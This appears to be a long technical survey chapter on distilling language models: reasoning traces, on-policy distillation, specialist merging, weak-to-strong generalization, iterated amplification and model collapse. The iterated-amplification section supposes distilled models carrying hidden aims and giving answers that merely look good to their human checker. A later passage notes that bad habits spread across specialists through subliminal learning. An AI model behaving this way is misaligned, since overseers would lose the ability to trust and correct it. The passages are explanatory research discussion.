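In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from solutions it finds itself, and a weak model finds few good ones. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, performance on AIME did not really improve, and the models became repetitive as their answers got longer. The distilled student learned from solutions that a model of 671 billion parameters had already found.

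The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, so it shows the advantage of distillation only for a developer who already has a good teacher. It also tests only one version of reinforcement learning on one base model. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the two methods as complementary, because reinforcement learning after distillation could improve the students substantially and because a developer who wants to surpass the best existing models has no teacher to copy.

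The gains were also uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it scored well below GPT-4o on graduate-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) and on programming (16.9% against 32.9%).

### Why the two results differ

The studies of 2023 and 2025 differ in several ways, and no experiment has isolated which differences explain their results. The skill being taught probably matters a great deal. A student can answer a factual question only if it has stored the fact, and a hundred thousand conversations cover a tiny fraction of the facts in an encyclopaedia. A mathematical method applies to many problems, and R1's reasoning traces show such methods step by step. DeepSeek did not test the distilled models on plain factual recall, so its results do not contradict the failure on Natural Questions.

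The training sets also differed. DeepSeek's was almost 30 times the size of Berkeley's largest, and its engineers had removed incorrect solutions, whereas the Berkeley conversations were whatever users had chosen to post. Mathematics and programming made up three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples, so in a sense DeepSeek was doing narrow imitation, which had already worked in 2023.

The base models had also improved. DeepSeek's two smallest students started from Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. DeepSeek's results fit Gudibande and colleagues' prediction that imitation would be effective for developers with a strong base model.

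### Small students and long reasoning

A base model can also be too small to benefit from a strong teacher's reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, gave ten students the same 7,500 mathematics problems with either long or short solutions. The long ones came from a reasoning model and included checks and changes of approach, while the short ones came from an ordinary model of similar size. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests:

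| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The study's four Llama students followed the same pattern, with the change again somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The exact crossing point is uncertain because some of the tests are short. AIME has only 30 problems, and a two-problem difference there accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between long and short solutions for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The differences for the smallest and largest students are harder to explain by chance.

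The size of the teacher had a similar but weaker effect. The 0.5-billion-parameter student learned more from a teacher with 3 billion parameters than from one with 72 billion (20.4 against 16.9), but the 32-billion-parameter student learned more from the large teacher (59.5 against 53.0). The choice made almost no difference to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. This resembles the capacity gap in learning from probabilities, although here the student fails to make use of a text rather than to match a distribution.

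Lack of knowledge seems to be part of the cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size. In the student's predictions, training on long solutions most changed the rank of words such as "wait" and "but", which reasoning models write when they reconsider a step. A small student may therefore pick up the phrases of careful reasoning more easily than the ability to find a mistake, much as the imitation models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's use of lists.

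The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

DeepSeek's smallest student did well on long traces despite having only 1.5 billion parameters. It started from a base model specialised in mathematics and trained on about a hundred times as many examples as the students of Li and colleagues. The gap may therefore exist partly because small models need more training before long reasoning helps them.

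### Whether a trace has to be correct

A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati trained student models on incorrect reasoning traces to test whether they learn from a trace by learning the method in it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where a program can check every step. They solved the mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest total of steps so far and estimated steps to the goal. Each training example contained a maze, a trace listing the A* operations in order, and the path through the maze. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these examples. They trained other models on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the trace from an unrelated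 maze.

The share of test mazes solved, in percent, was:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| With random walls | Same kind | Not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| With random walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Including a trace improved accuracy enormously, even when the trace belonged to a different maze. Shuffled traces did better than matching ones in nine of the ten combinations of training and test mazes, though sometimes by a negligible margin. In a smaller training set, accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers shuffled a larger share of the traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A student may learn to ignore the content of traces that are always irrelevant, but traces that are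 usually right and sometimes wrong mislead it.

Correct traces did not reliably teach the search method either. In the main experiment, when students trained on correct traces solved familiar mazes, their traces were valid 98% of the time. In a separate test with less training data and longer searches, only 52% of correct solutions to the hardest mazes had valid traces. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the students trained on mazes with random walls from 56% to 89% on mazes of the same kind, but the share of their correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

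These models were small and learned a single kind of puzzle, and their traces came from an algorithm instead of a larger model. The researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, applied the test to questions about short texts, such as where someone was working while they held another job. A correct trace named the type of question and the relevant fact. An incorrect trace gave the wrong type and an irrelevant fact, but the answer after it was still correct. Training on incorrect traces did not consistently make the students less accurate.

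In a follow-up, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), three of four student models learned most from R1's long, wandering traces, which people found the hardest to follow. Short traces constructed by rule, whether correct or not, produced the least accurate students. R1's traces contained far more text, so their advantage could come from length, variety or content.

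One possible explanation is that a trace works as memory, carrying results from one run of the network to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens can store the state of a computation in a form that does not match their meaning in English. The content can still matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from a trace had little effect on performance, which suggests that the trace helps mainly through its intermediate results. Intermediate results from another problem would hardly help with a long multiplication, so the maze result probably does not hold for every task.

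Filtering by final answer may therefore be good enough for developers, even though it lets faulty reasoning through. It gives less assurance to anyone who plans to read the student's reasoning traces and rely on them.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

Teachers can also write text for pretraining, where the student learns most of its facts. Developers mainly have the teacher rephrase existing documents or write new material. For example, the teacher might turn a rambling forum post about a leaking tap into a clear guide or a list of questions and answers. In rephrased text, most of the facts come from the original document, and the teacher contributes clarity and format. When the teacher writes something new, such as textbook chapters with exercises, the facts come from its weights, along with any errors and gaps.

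*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested how much of each kind of synthetic text to mix with ordinary web text. The researchers trained models of several sizes on different amounts of data and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on text held back for evaluation. For documents rephrased as high-quality prose, the best share was about 30% at every scale they tested. For documents rephrased as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smaller set-ups towards 30% in the larger ones. For textbook-style material, it was often under 5% in small set-ups. That share grew with scale but generally stayed below the shares for rephrased text.

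The low share for textbooks may be due to their limited variety, since a teacher model that writes thousands of chapters tends to repeat topics and phrasing. Rephrased documents cover the same range of subjects as the original web pages.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that successful projects typically keep synthetic data below 20% of the training mixture, check its quality and retain a large amount of text from other sources, which helps to preserve variety if later models train on model output again. The 20% figure describes what developers have done in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so it does not show that 30% is too much. The 30% result is also limited, because the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out text may not produce the best model for mathematics or programming.

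## On-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation is meant to provide that practice, which matters most in long texts, where one early mistake can lead to many more.

### How errors accumulate

The problem is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

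A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the task has T steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case it never gets back to familiar ground, so one mistake spoils every step that remains. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

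In the worst case, an error rate of one in 10,000 leads to about 50 bad tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 200 in a text of 2,000. If the learner recovered from each mistake immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2 on average. Real models usually do better than the worst case. Errors can grow more slowly when the choices are discrete, as tokens are, and a suitable loss function sometimes stops them from compounding.

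*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner performs the task itself, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner got into, and the learner trains on those labels before trying again. In the experiments, a human was the expert for a learner steering a car in a racing game, and a planning program was the expert for one playing Super Mario Bros. Song and Zheng point out that the method slows the growth of errors only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can imitate the recovery. Neither condition always holds for language models.

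### The algorithm

For a language model, one round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt at a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes its own probabilities at every position. It does not write anything, so one pass over the text is enough.
3. The algorithm compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer together.
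4. The updated student writes new attempts.

The usual objective is to minimise

L(θ) = E [ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where π_θ is the student with weights θ, π_T is the teacher, x is the prompt, y is the student's attempt and y_<t is the part of it before position t. E is the average over prompts and over attempts that the current student writes. The student comes first in the divergence, so this is the reverse KL.

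Many developers use a cheaper estimate that looks only at the token the student wrote, y_t. The student's score for that token is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In the Australian example from the first section, the teacher gave Canberra 0.80 and Sydney 0.15, and the student gave them 0.60 and 0.30. If the student writes "Canberra" the score is about +0.29, and if it writes "Sydney" the score is −0.69. Averaged over everything the student might write, the score is −0.105, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed.

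*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of such scores. A small student model got a trick question wrong because it treated the question as pure arithmetic and missed that ice cubes melt in a frying pan. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The final wrong answer got no penalty because the teacher gave it a high probability after that reasoning.

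A negative score contains no information about what the student should have written. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the student's scores for the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gives the right token almost no probability, its score barely rises. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary supplies the missing information, but it takes much more memory.

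### What each direction of KL rewards

Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two might begin two valid proofs, and the third might begin nonsense. Here are two students that cannot match it exactly:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform student because that student still writes both valid proofs. The other student has nearly dropped one of them, which adds 1.57 to its sum, though the other terms bring the total down. Reverse KL is lower for the student that has settled on one proof. It penalises the uniform student for starting the nonsense a third of the time, while the missing proof has little effect on the other student's score because that student hardly ever writes it.

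Reverse KL therefore tends to produce a student whose outputs are less often bad but also less varied. That suits a small model that has to give one good answer, but it is a drawback if users want several different answers or if the student will later be trained with reinforcement learning, which relies on varied attempts.

### Generalized Knowledge Distillation

The direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated them that way in a method they called Generalized Knowledge Distillation, from which most current versions descend. Its objective is

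L = (1 − λ) × E_fixed[D] + λ × E_student[D]

where D is any divergence between teacher and student, E_fixed averages it over a fixed set of texts, and E_student averages it over texts the student writes. With λ = 0 and forward KL, this is ordinary distillation on probabilities. With λ = 1, it is fully on-policy.

The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. All the models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is useful only once the student can generate passable text. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. No single divergence was best for every task. The main results for summarisation and arithmetic used forward KL.

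Later results were more mixed. In *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compared the method with ordinary distillation from the same teacher. The on-policy student did better on school arithmetic (35.1% against 33.4%) but solved fewer programming problems at the first try (22.9% against 26.8%). They blame the poor quality of the student's early attempts, many of which stopped before giving an answer. Blending the student's own probabilities into the target, so that the student had to change less at each step, raised the scores to 39.9% in arithmetic and 29.0% in programming.

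### What it costs

Thinking Machines measured how much compute on-policy distillation takes on competition mathematics. The student, an 8-billion-parameter base model, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 solutions written by another model. Raising its score to 70% took about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning on written solutions would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation therefore needed about one-ninth of the compute if the solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth if a teacher had to write them.

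Both ratios depend on an extrapolation, because nobody ran the 2-million-prompt training. Measured figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which Thinking Machines cites, also favor on-policy distillation. With a similar starting model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

On-policy distillation needs less compute than reinforcement learning because it gives more feedback on each attempt. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of several thousand tokens typically earns a single score, so it takes many attempts for the model to learn which steps mattered. On-policy distillation scores every token. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The distilled model matched the trained one in fewer than 10 steps, using 50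 to 100 times less compute. As in DeepSeek's comparison, these figures leave out the teacher's compute.

### Merging specialists into one model

By 2026, developers were using the method to combine several models as well as to shrink one. They copy a general model, train each copy in a different field, usually with reinforcement learning, and then distil all the specialists into one student. The software sends each of the student's attempts to the specialist in the attempt's field for correction.

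*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven such teachers. They score only the tokens the student wrote, and the student gets no separate reward for correct answers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, web search, safety and knowing when not to answer. Each has 250 billion parameters, too many for the processors to hold all twelve at once, so the engineers keep one loaded and swap in the others from ordinary memory as needed. Solar's teachers supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's teachers, of which there are more than ten, do the same.

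Developers could instead average the specialists' weights, since the specialists started as copies of one model. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model with five specialists, says that averaging and fine-tuning on one field after another both often improve one field at the expense of another. The Solar report argues against fine-tuning on the specialists' written solutions because the student would get no guidance after its own mistakes.

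Other results suggest that the simpler methods achieve most of the improvement. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging the weights of specialists in text and images closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and its teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on fixed text did as well as the on-policy method. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have not diverged far from the student.

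When the procedure works, the student becomes almost as good as the specialist. Researchers at Nvidia and UCLA repeated the mathematics part with Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2 models. The student's score on four sets of competition problems rose from 67.1% to 74.1%, and its specialist teacher scored 74.4%.

### When a better teacher does not help

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) reports that a stronger teacher can fail where a weaker one succeeds. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from the same project, and the other, JustRL-1.5B, was a copy of the student given further reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher, but the student learned nothing useful from it. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher,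 the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

The researchers then made JustRL-1.5B the student. When its earlier version was the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to almost exactly the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation makes a student write more like its teacher, which may lower its accuracy.

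Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that for on-policy distillation to work, teacher and student must reason in similar ways and the teacher must have learned something the student's training did not cover. DeepSeek's two models had learned from the same R1 text, so the larger one had little to add. Another 7-billion-parameter model that had undergone further reinforcement learning helped the small student substantially.

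In their successful runs, the overlap between the two models' most probable tokens rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Training only on the shared tokens worked almost as well as training on all the student's likely tokens, which suggests that the method mainly changes the relative probabilities of tokens the student was already likely to write. This fits the weakness in the scoring rule, which does little to raise the probability of tokens the student would almost never write. If the overlap is low at the start, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written solutions first can raise it. Doing so with 200,000 solutions clearly improved a base-model student's final results.

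The teacher's advice also gets worse as the attempt gets longer. The researchers cut off long student attempts at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training on attempts of up to 10,000 or 15,000 tokens eventually became unstable, and with the 15,000-token limit the instability began at the end of the attempts and spread towards the beginning. This is a serious limitation for models that reason at length or carry out long tasks.

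A teacher can be trained to correct a student's attempts before distillation begins. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, gave a teacher unfinished student attempts and rewarded it for reaching the right answer without changing what the student had written. During distillation, this teacher also took over briefly at points where the student failed to reconsider a step. The student averaged 47.65% on eight mathematics tests, 8.28 points more than with standard on-policy distillation. Most of that gain probably comes from the takeovers, since an earlier method that used them with a teacher that lacked this training reached 45.35%.

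### Same-origin and cross-origin pairs

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) traces much of the difference between good and bad pairs to whether the teacher and student derive from the same base model (same-origin) or different ones (cross-origin). A 7-billion-parameter student learned much more from a same-origin teacher of its own size than from a cross-origin teacher with 14 billion parameters and clearly higher scores. In the April experiments, JustRL-1.5B shared the student's base model and DeepSeek's larger model did not, so origin may explain part of that result too. It may also be why Thinking Machines got slightly better results from Qwen3-8B, which shares the student's base model, than from the 32-billion-parameter model it had planned to use.

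Students that practised only on English mathematics problems with a same-origin teacher came close to the teacher's level on Chinese problems, chains of linked problems and programming. Students with a cross-origin teacher improved mainly on the kind of problem they had practised. Students learned as much from a set of 25,000 problems that the teacher failed on all four tries as from a set it always solved. Filtering by correct answers would have removed all the problems in the unsolved set.

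This broad reach causes problems when several specialists teach one student. Li, Kong and colleagues combined a cross-origin mathematics specialist with a same-origin specialist assigned to science and following instructions. As they gave the mathematics specialist a larger share of the prompts, the student got worse at mathematics. The same-origin specialist was also very good at mathematics, and the student learned the subject more easily from it than from the mathematics specialist.

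Sending each prompt to the right specialist therefore does not confine that specialist's influence to its own field. The researchers warn developers not to treat this routing as a safety boundary, because a bad habit could spread to areas where nobody is checking for it. A student that started from the same model as its teacher can even pick up the teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

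### Stored attempts often suffice

Generating fresh attempts during training takes more compute than any other part of the procedure, and it may not be needed. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026), Zhao, Fu and colleagues had the student write all its attempts before training began, ran the teacher over them once, and reused the stored text and scores throughout. They still recomputed the student's own probabilities at each step. This version did better for 14 of 17 pairs of models, by up to 13.6 percentage points, and trained up to 11.4 times faster. For the other three pairs, it was at most 2.6 points behind.

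The benefit was usually largest when the two models' likely tokens overlapped least at the start. These are average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems (in percent):

| Student and teacher | Initial overlap | Before training | Fresh attempts | Stored attempts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 62.5 | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B and 30B | 62.5 | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
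| Nemotron-Cascade-2 and its specialist | 89.3 | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Zhao and colleagues think that a poorly matched student's fresh attempts get longer and stranger during training, until the teacher is correcting text it would never have written. The first attempts are shorter and closer to what the teacher would write. Replacing them with the teacher's own solutions gave worse results, so the original argument for training on the student's own mistakes still holds, but the mistakes don't have to be recent.

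Their results on preparation differ from those of the April study. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions beforehand raised the overlap slightly but lowered the final scores. This may be because their students had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the April student was a base model that had not. Both studies trained on mathematics, so neither shows what works best for conversation or long tasks with tools.

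### Self-distillation

The teacher can also be another version of the student. Thinking Machines used an earlier version to restore instruction-following that later training had weakened. It had trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat. This raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but cut its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier version of the student in the same way, for areas that none of its specialists covers.

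Fine-tuning a model on its own answers does not preserve its abilities. When Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-32B, the model got worse at following instructions. According to the company, each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each update changes the model a little. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors build up. A fixed teacher, by contrast, keeps correcting the student towards the same behaviour.

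A current copy of the student can teach it something new if the copy has extra information. Let c stand for that information and θ′ for the copy's weights. The loss at each position becomes

KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ′(· | x, c, y_<t) )

The teacher and the student read the same attempt, but only the teacher sees extra information. Song and Zheng describe methods in which this information is a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt. With it, the teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model than the student. But a teacher that has seen the answer may approve a step towards it that the student had no way to justify.

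### Context distillation

When c is a prompt or a set of instructions, the procedure is called context distillation, and it moves the prompt's effect into the weights. Suppose a company puts 2,000 tokens of instructions in front of every conversation, including one to use British spelling. The model might give "colour" a probability of 0.95 with the instructions and 0.30 without them. (These figures are invented.) Training raises the 0.30 towards 0.95, and it moves every other probability that the instructions affect towards its value with the instructions. The company can then leave the instructions out, which saves the computation needed to process them each time and frees space in the model's input.

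The student learns only what affects the teacher's probabilities during training. If the instructions include a rule about refunds but no practice conversation mentions refunds, the rule has little effect on those probabilities, and the student is unlikely to learn it. New facts are also harder to transfer this way than habits, at least when the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote, because the student rarely writes a name or date it doesn't know. Thinking Machines had the same difficulty teaching facts from its internal documents, so it used ordinary training on the text for the facts and on-policy distillation only to restore behaviour.

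Once an instruction's effect is in the weights, people can change it only with more training. Researchers have also tried the reverse, turning what a model learned in training back into a document.

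## Stronger students and repeated transfer over many generations

Most of the transfers described so far happen once, from a stronger teacher to a weaker student. But developers usually want their next flagship model to be stronger than any model available to teach it, and its output may help train the model after that. Repeated transfer has improved some models and degraded others. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went from random moves to superhuman play by training on its own games, while language models trained only on their predecessors' text have become worse over the generations.

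### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether a student model can outperform its teacher. They used small base models from the GPT-4 family to label training examples for large ones. Pretraining the largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72%, and the student's ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered is

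(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

A perfect copy of the teacher would score 60%, so this student must answer at least 12% of the questions differently from its teacher.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of sizes, though the amount varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
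| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% with some teachers close to the student's size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but when the models were close in size it had little effect or did some harm. The poor result on predicting people's preferences matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements alone would probably work badly for models more capable than people.

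The low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found in ordinary distillation is an advantage when the student is stronger than its teacher. When the student was much stronger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Larger students learned fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones.

One experiment supports the researchers' view that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. They trained a simple classifier on the student's internal features, using correct answers. Its accuracy was 72% before the student was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, not far below the 82% that came from fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers.

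The experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included discussions of similar questions, but no text contains examples of abilities beyond the human level. In one small test of this concern, an image model pretrained without labels still did clearly better than the weak classifier that taught it. A future model may also predict what people would say so well that it learns to reproduce their errors.

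Later theory supports part of the finding. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, and its experiments with language models agree with the theory. It also finds that the teacher's accuracy, and how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy, limit the student's results, and that too much training on the teacher's labels does harm. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), however, finds that in its statistical framework a student trained on weak labels does not approach the right answer even with unlimited data, because the teacher's errors are systematic and do not average out. Both results can be true, since a student may outperform its teacher and still fall short of the best it could do.

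### Search followed by distillation

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without a teacher better than itself. Its neural network takes a position in chess, shogi or Go and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore hundreds of possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best so far. How often the search tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's original set.

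For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The search runs 800 times and tries the moves 200, 560 and 40 times, which gives 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. (These figures are invented.) AlphaZero chooses its moves this way until the game ends, and the network then trains to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the game's result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The sum is the cross-entropy from ordinary distillation, with the search as the teacher. After training, the network's first guess is close to what the search had worked out, so the next search starts from a better position.

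The chain improves because the rules of the game expose errors. If the network overrates a move, the search may find the refutation. If the search misses it too, the program loses games, and the results enter the next round of training. Developers of language models do something similar when they test a model's solutions and train the next model only on those that pass.

### Iterated amplification

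Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, proposed a loop of this kind for tasks that have no rule to decide who won. A person splits each hard question into parts, gives the parts to many copies of the current model and combines their answers. This step, called amplification, produces a group that is slower than a single copy but can do more. Engineers then distil the group into a new model that gives the group's answers directly, and the person starts again with copies of the new model.

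Iterated amplification aims to produce models that exceed human abilities and still do what the person wants, a property that researchers call alignment. The argument is that a new model will be aligned if it learned by imitating a group of model copies that an aligned person directed. This assumes that every amplification and every distillation preserves alignment, which nobody has proved. The copies' answers might contain errors or hidden aims that the person can't detect once the answers are combined. A distilled model might also match the group on every training question but behave differently on others.

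Even a small risk in each round would matter over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of spoiling the alignment, and no later round repaired it, the chance of the alignment surviving 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. AlphaZero's mistakes made it lose games, but a model that has lost its alignment might keep giving answers that look good to the person checking them. The same difficulty arises when models do research on their successors.

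Burns and colleagues tested a chain with no human in it. On chess puzzles, the smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, that model labelled examples for a third, and the third labelled examples for the final student. This recovered more of the gap than training the final student directly on the smallest model's labels, especially for the largest students. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all at predicting people's preferences. The experiment measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so it did not test the assumption about alignment.

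### How a chain loses what it learned

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied chains in which each model trains on its predecessor's output and little or nothing corrects the result. They call the damage model collapse. In its early stage, the models lose the rare parts of the original data. In its late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety.

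The researchers identify three sources of error. Each model sees only a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. The first of these is enough to cause collapse, as a normal distribution (the bell curve) shows. Start with a mean of μ and a variance of σ². In each round, draw n numbers, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, throw the numbers away and draw the next n from the fit. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable, so the new mean is the sample's average, x̄, and the new variance is

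s² = (1/n) × Σ (x_i − x̄)²

This is slightly too low on average, because the numbers in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. In symbols,

Σ (x_i − x̄)² = Σ (x_i − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages nσ². The second averages σ², since the variance of x̄ is σ²/n. What remains is (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, about 13%, because a few chains with unusually high variance pull the average up.

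The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, removes the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. To see why, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.75. The mean also drifts away from its starting point, and nothing in the procedure brings it back.

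### Why rare cases go first

When the variance falls to 37%, the standard deviation falls to about 61%. If the mean has stayed in place, the share of numbers more than one original standard deviation from it falls from 32% to about 10%, roughly a threefold drop. Numbers more than three original standard deviations away become nearly 4,000 times rarer, going from about once in 370 draws to about once in 1.4 million.

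Separate categories, such as words or species, can vanish. In a sample of 1,000, a category with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing. That chance is 37% for a category with a probability of one in 1,000, and under 0.01% for one in 100. A model that reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly gives a missing category a probability of zero, so no later model can recover it. Eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being the last one equals its original share.

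Language models lose rare material less abruptly because they give some probability to text they have never seen. Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each generation wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The models kept some of what they had learned but got worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation trained on model output wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

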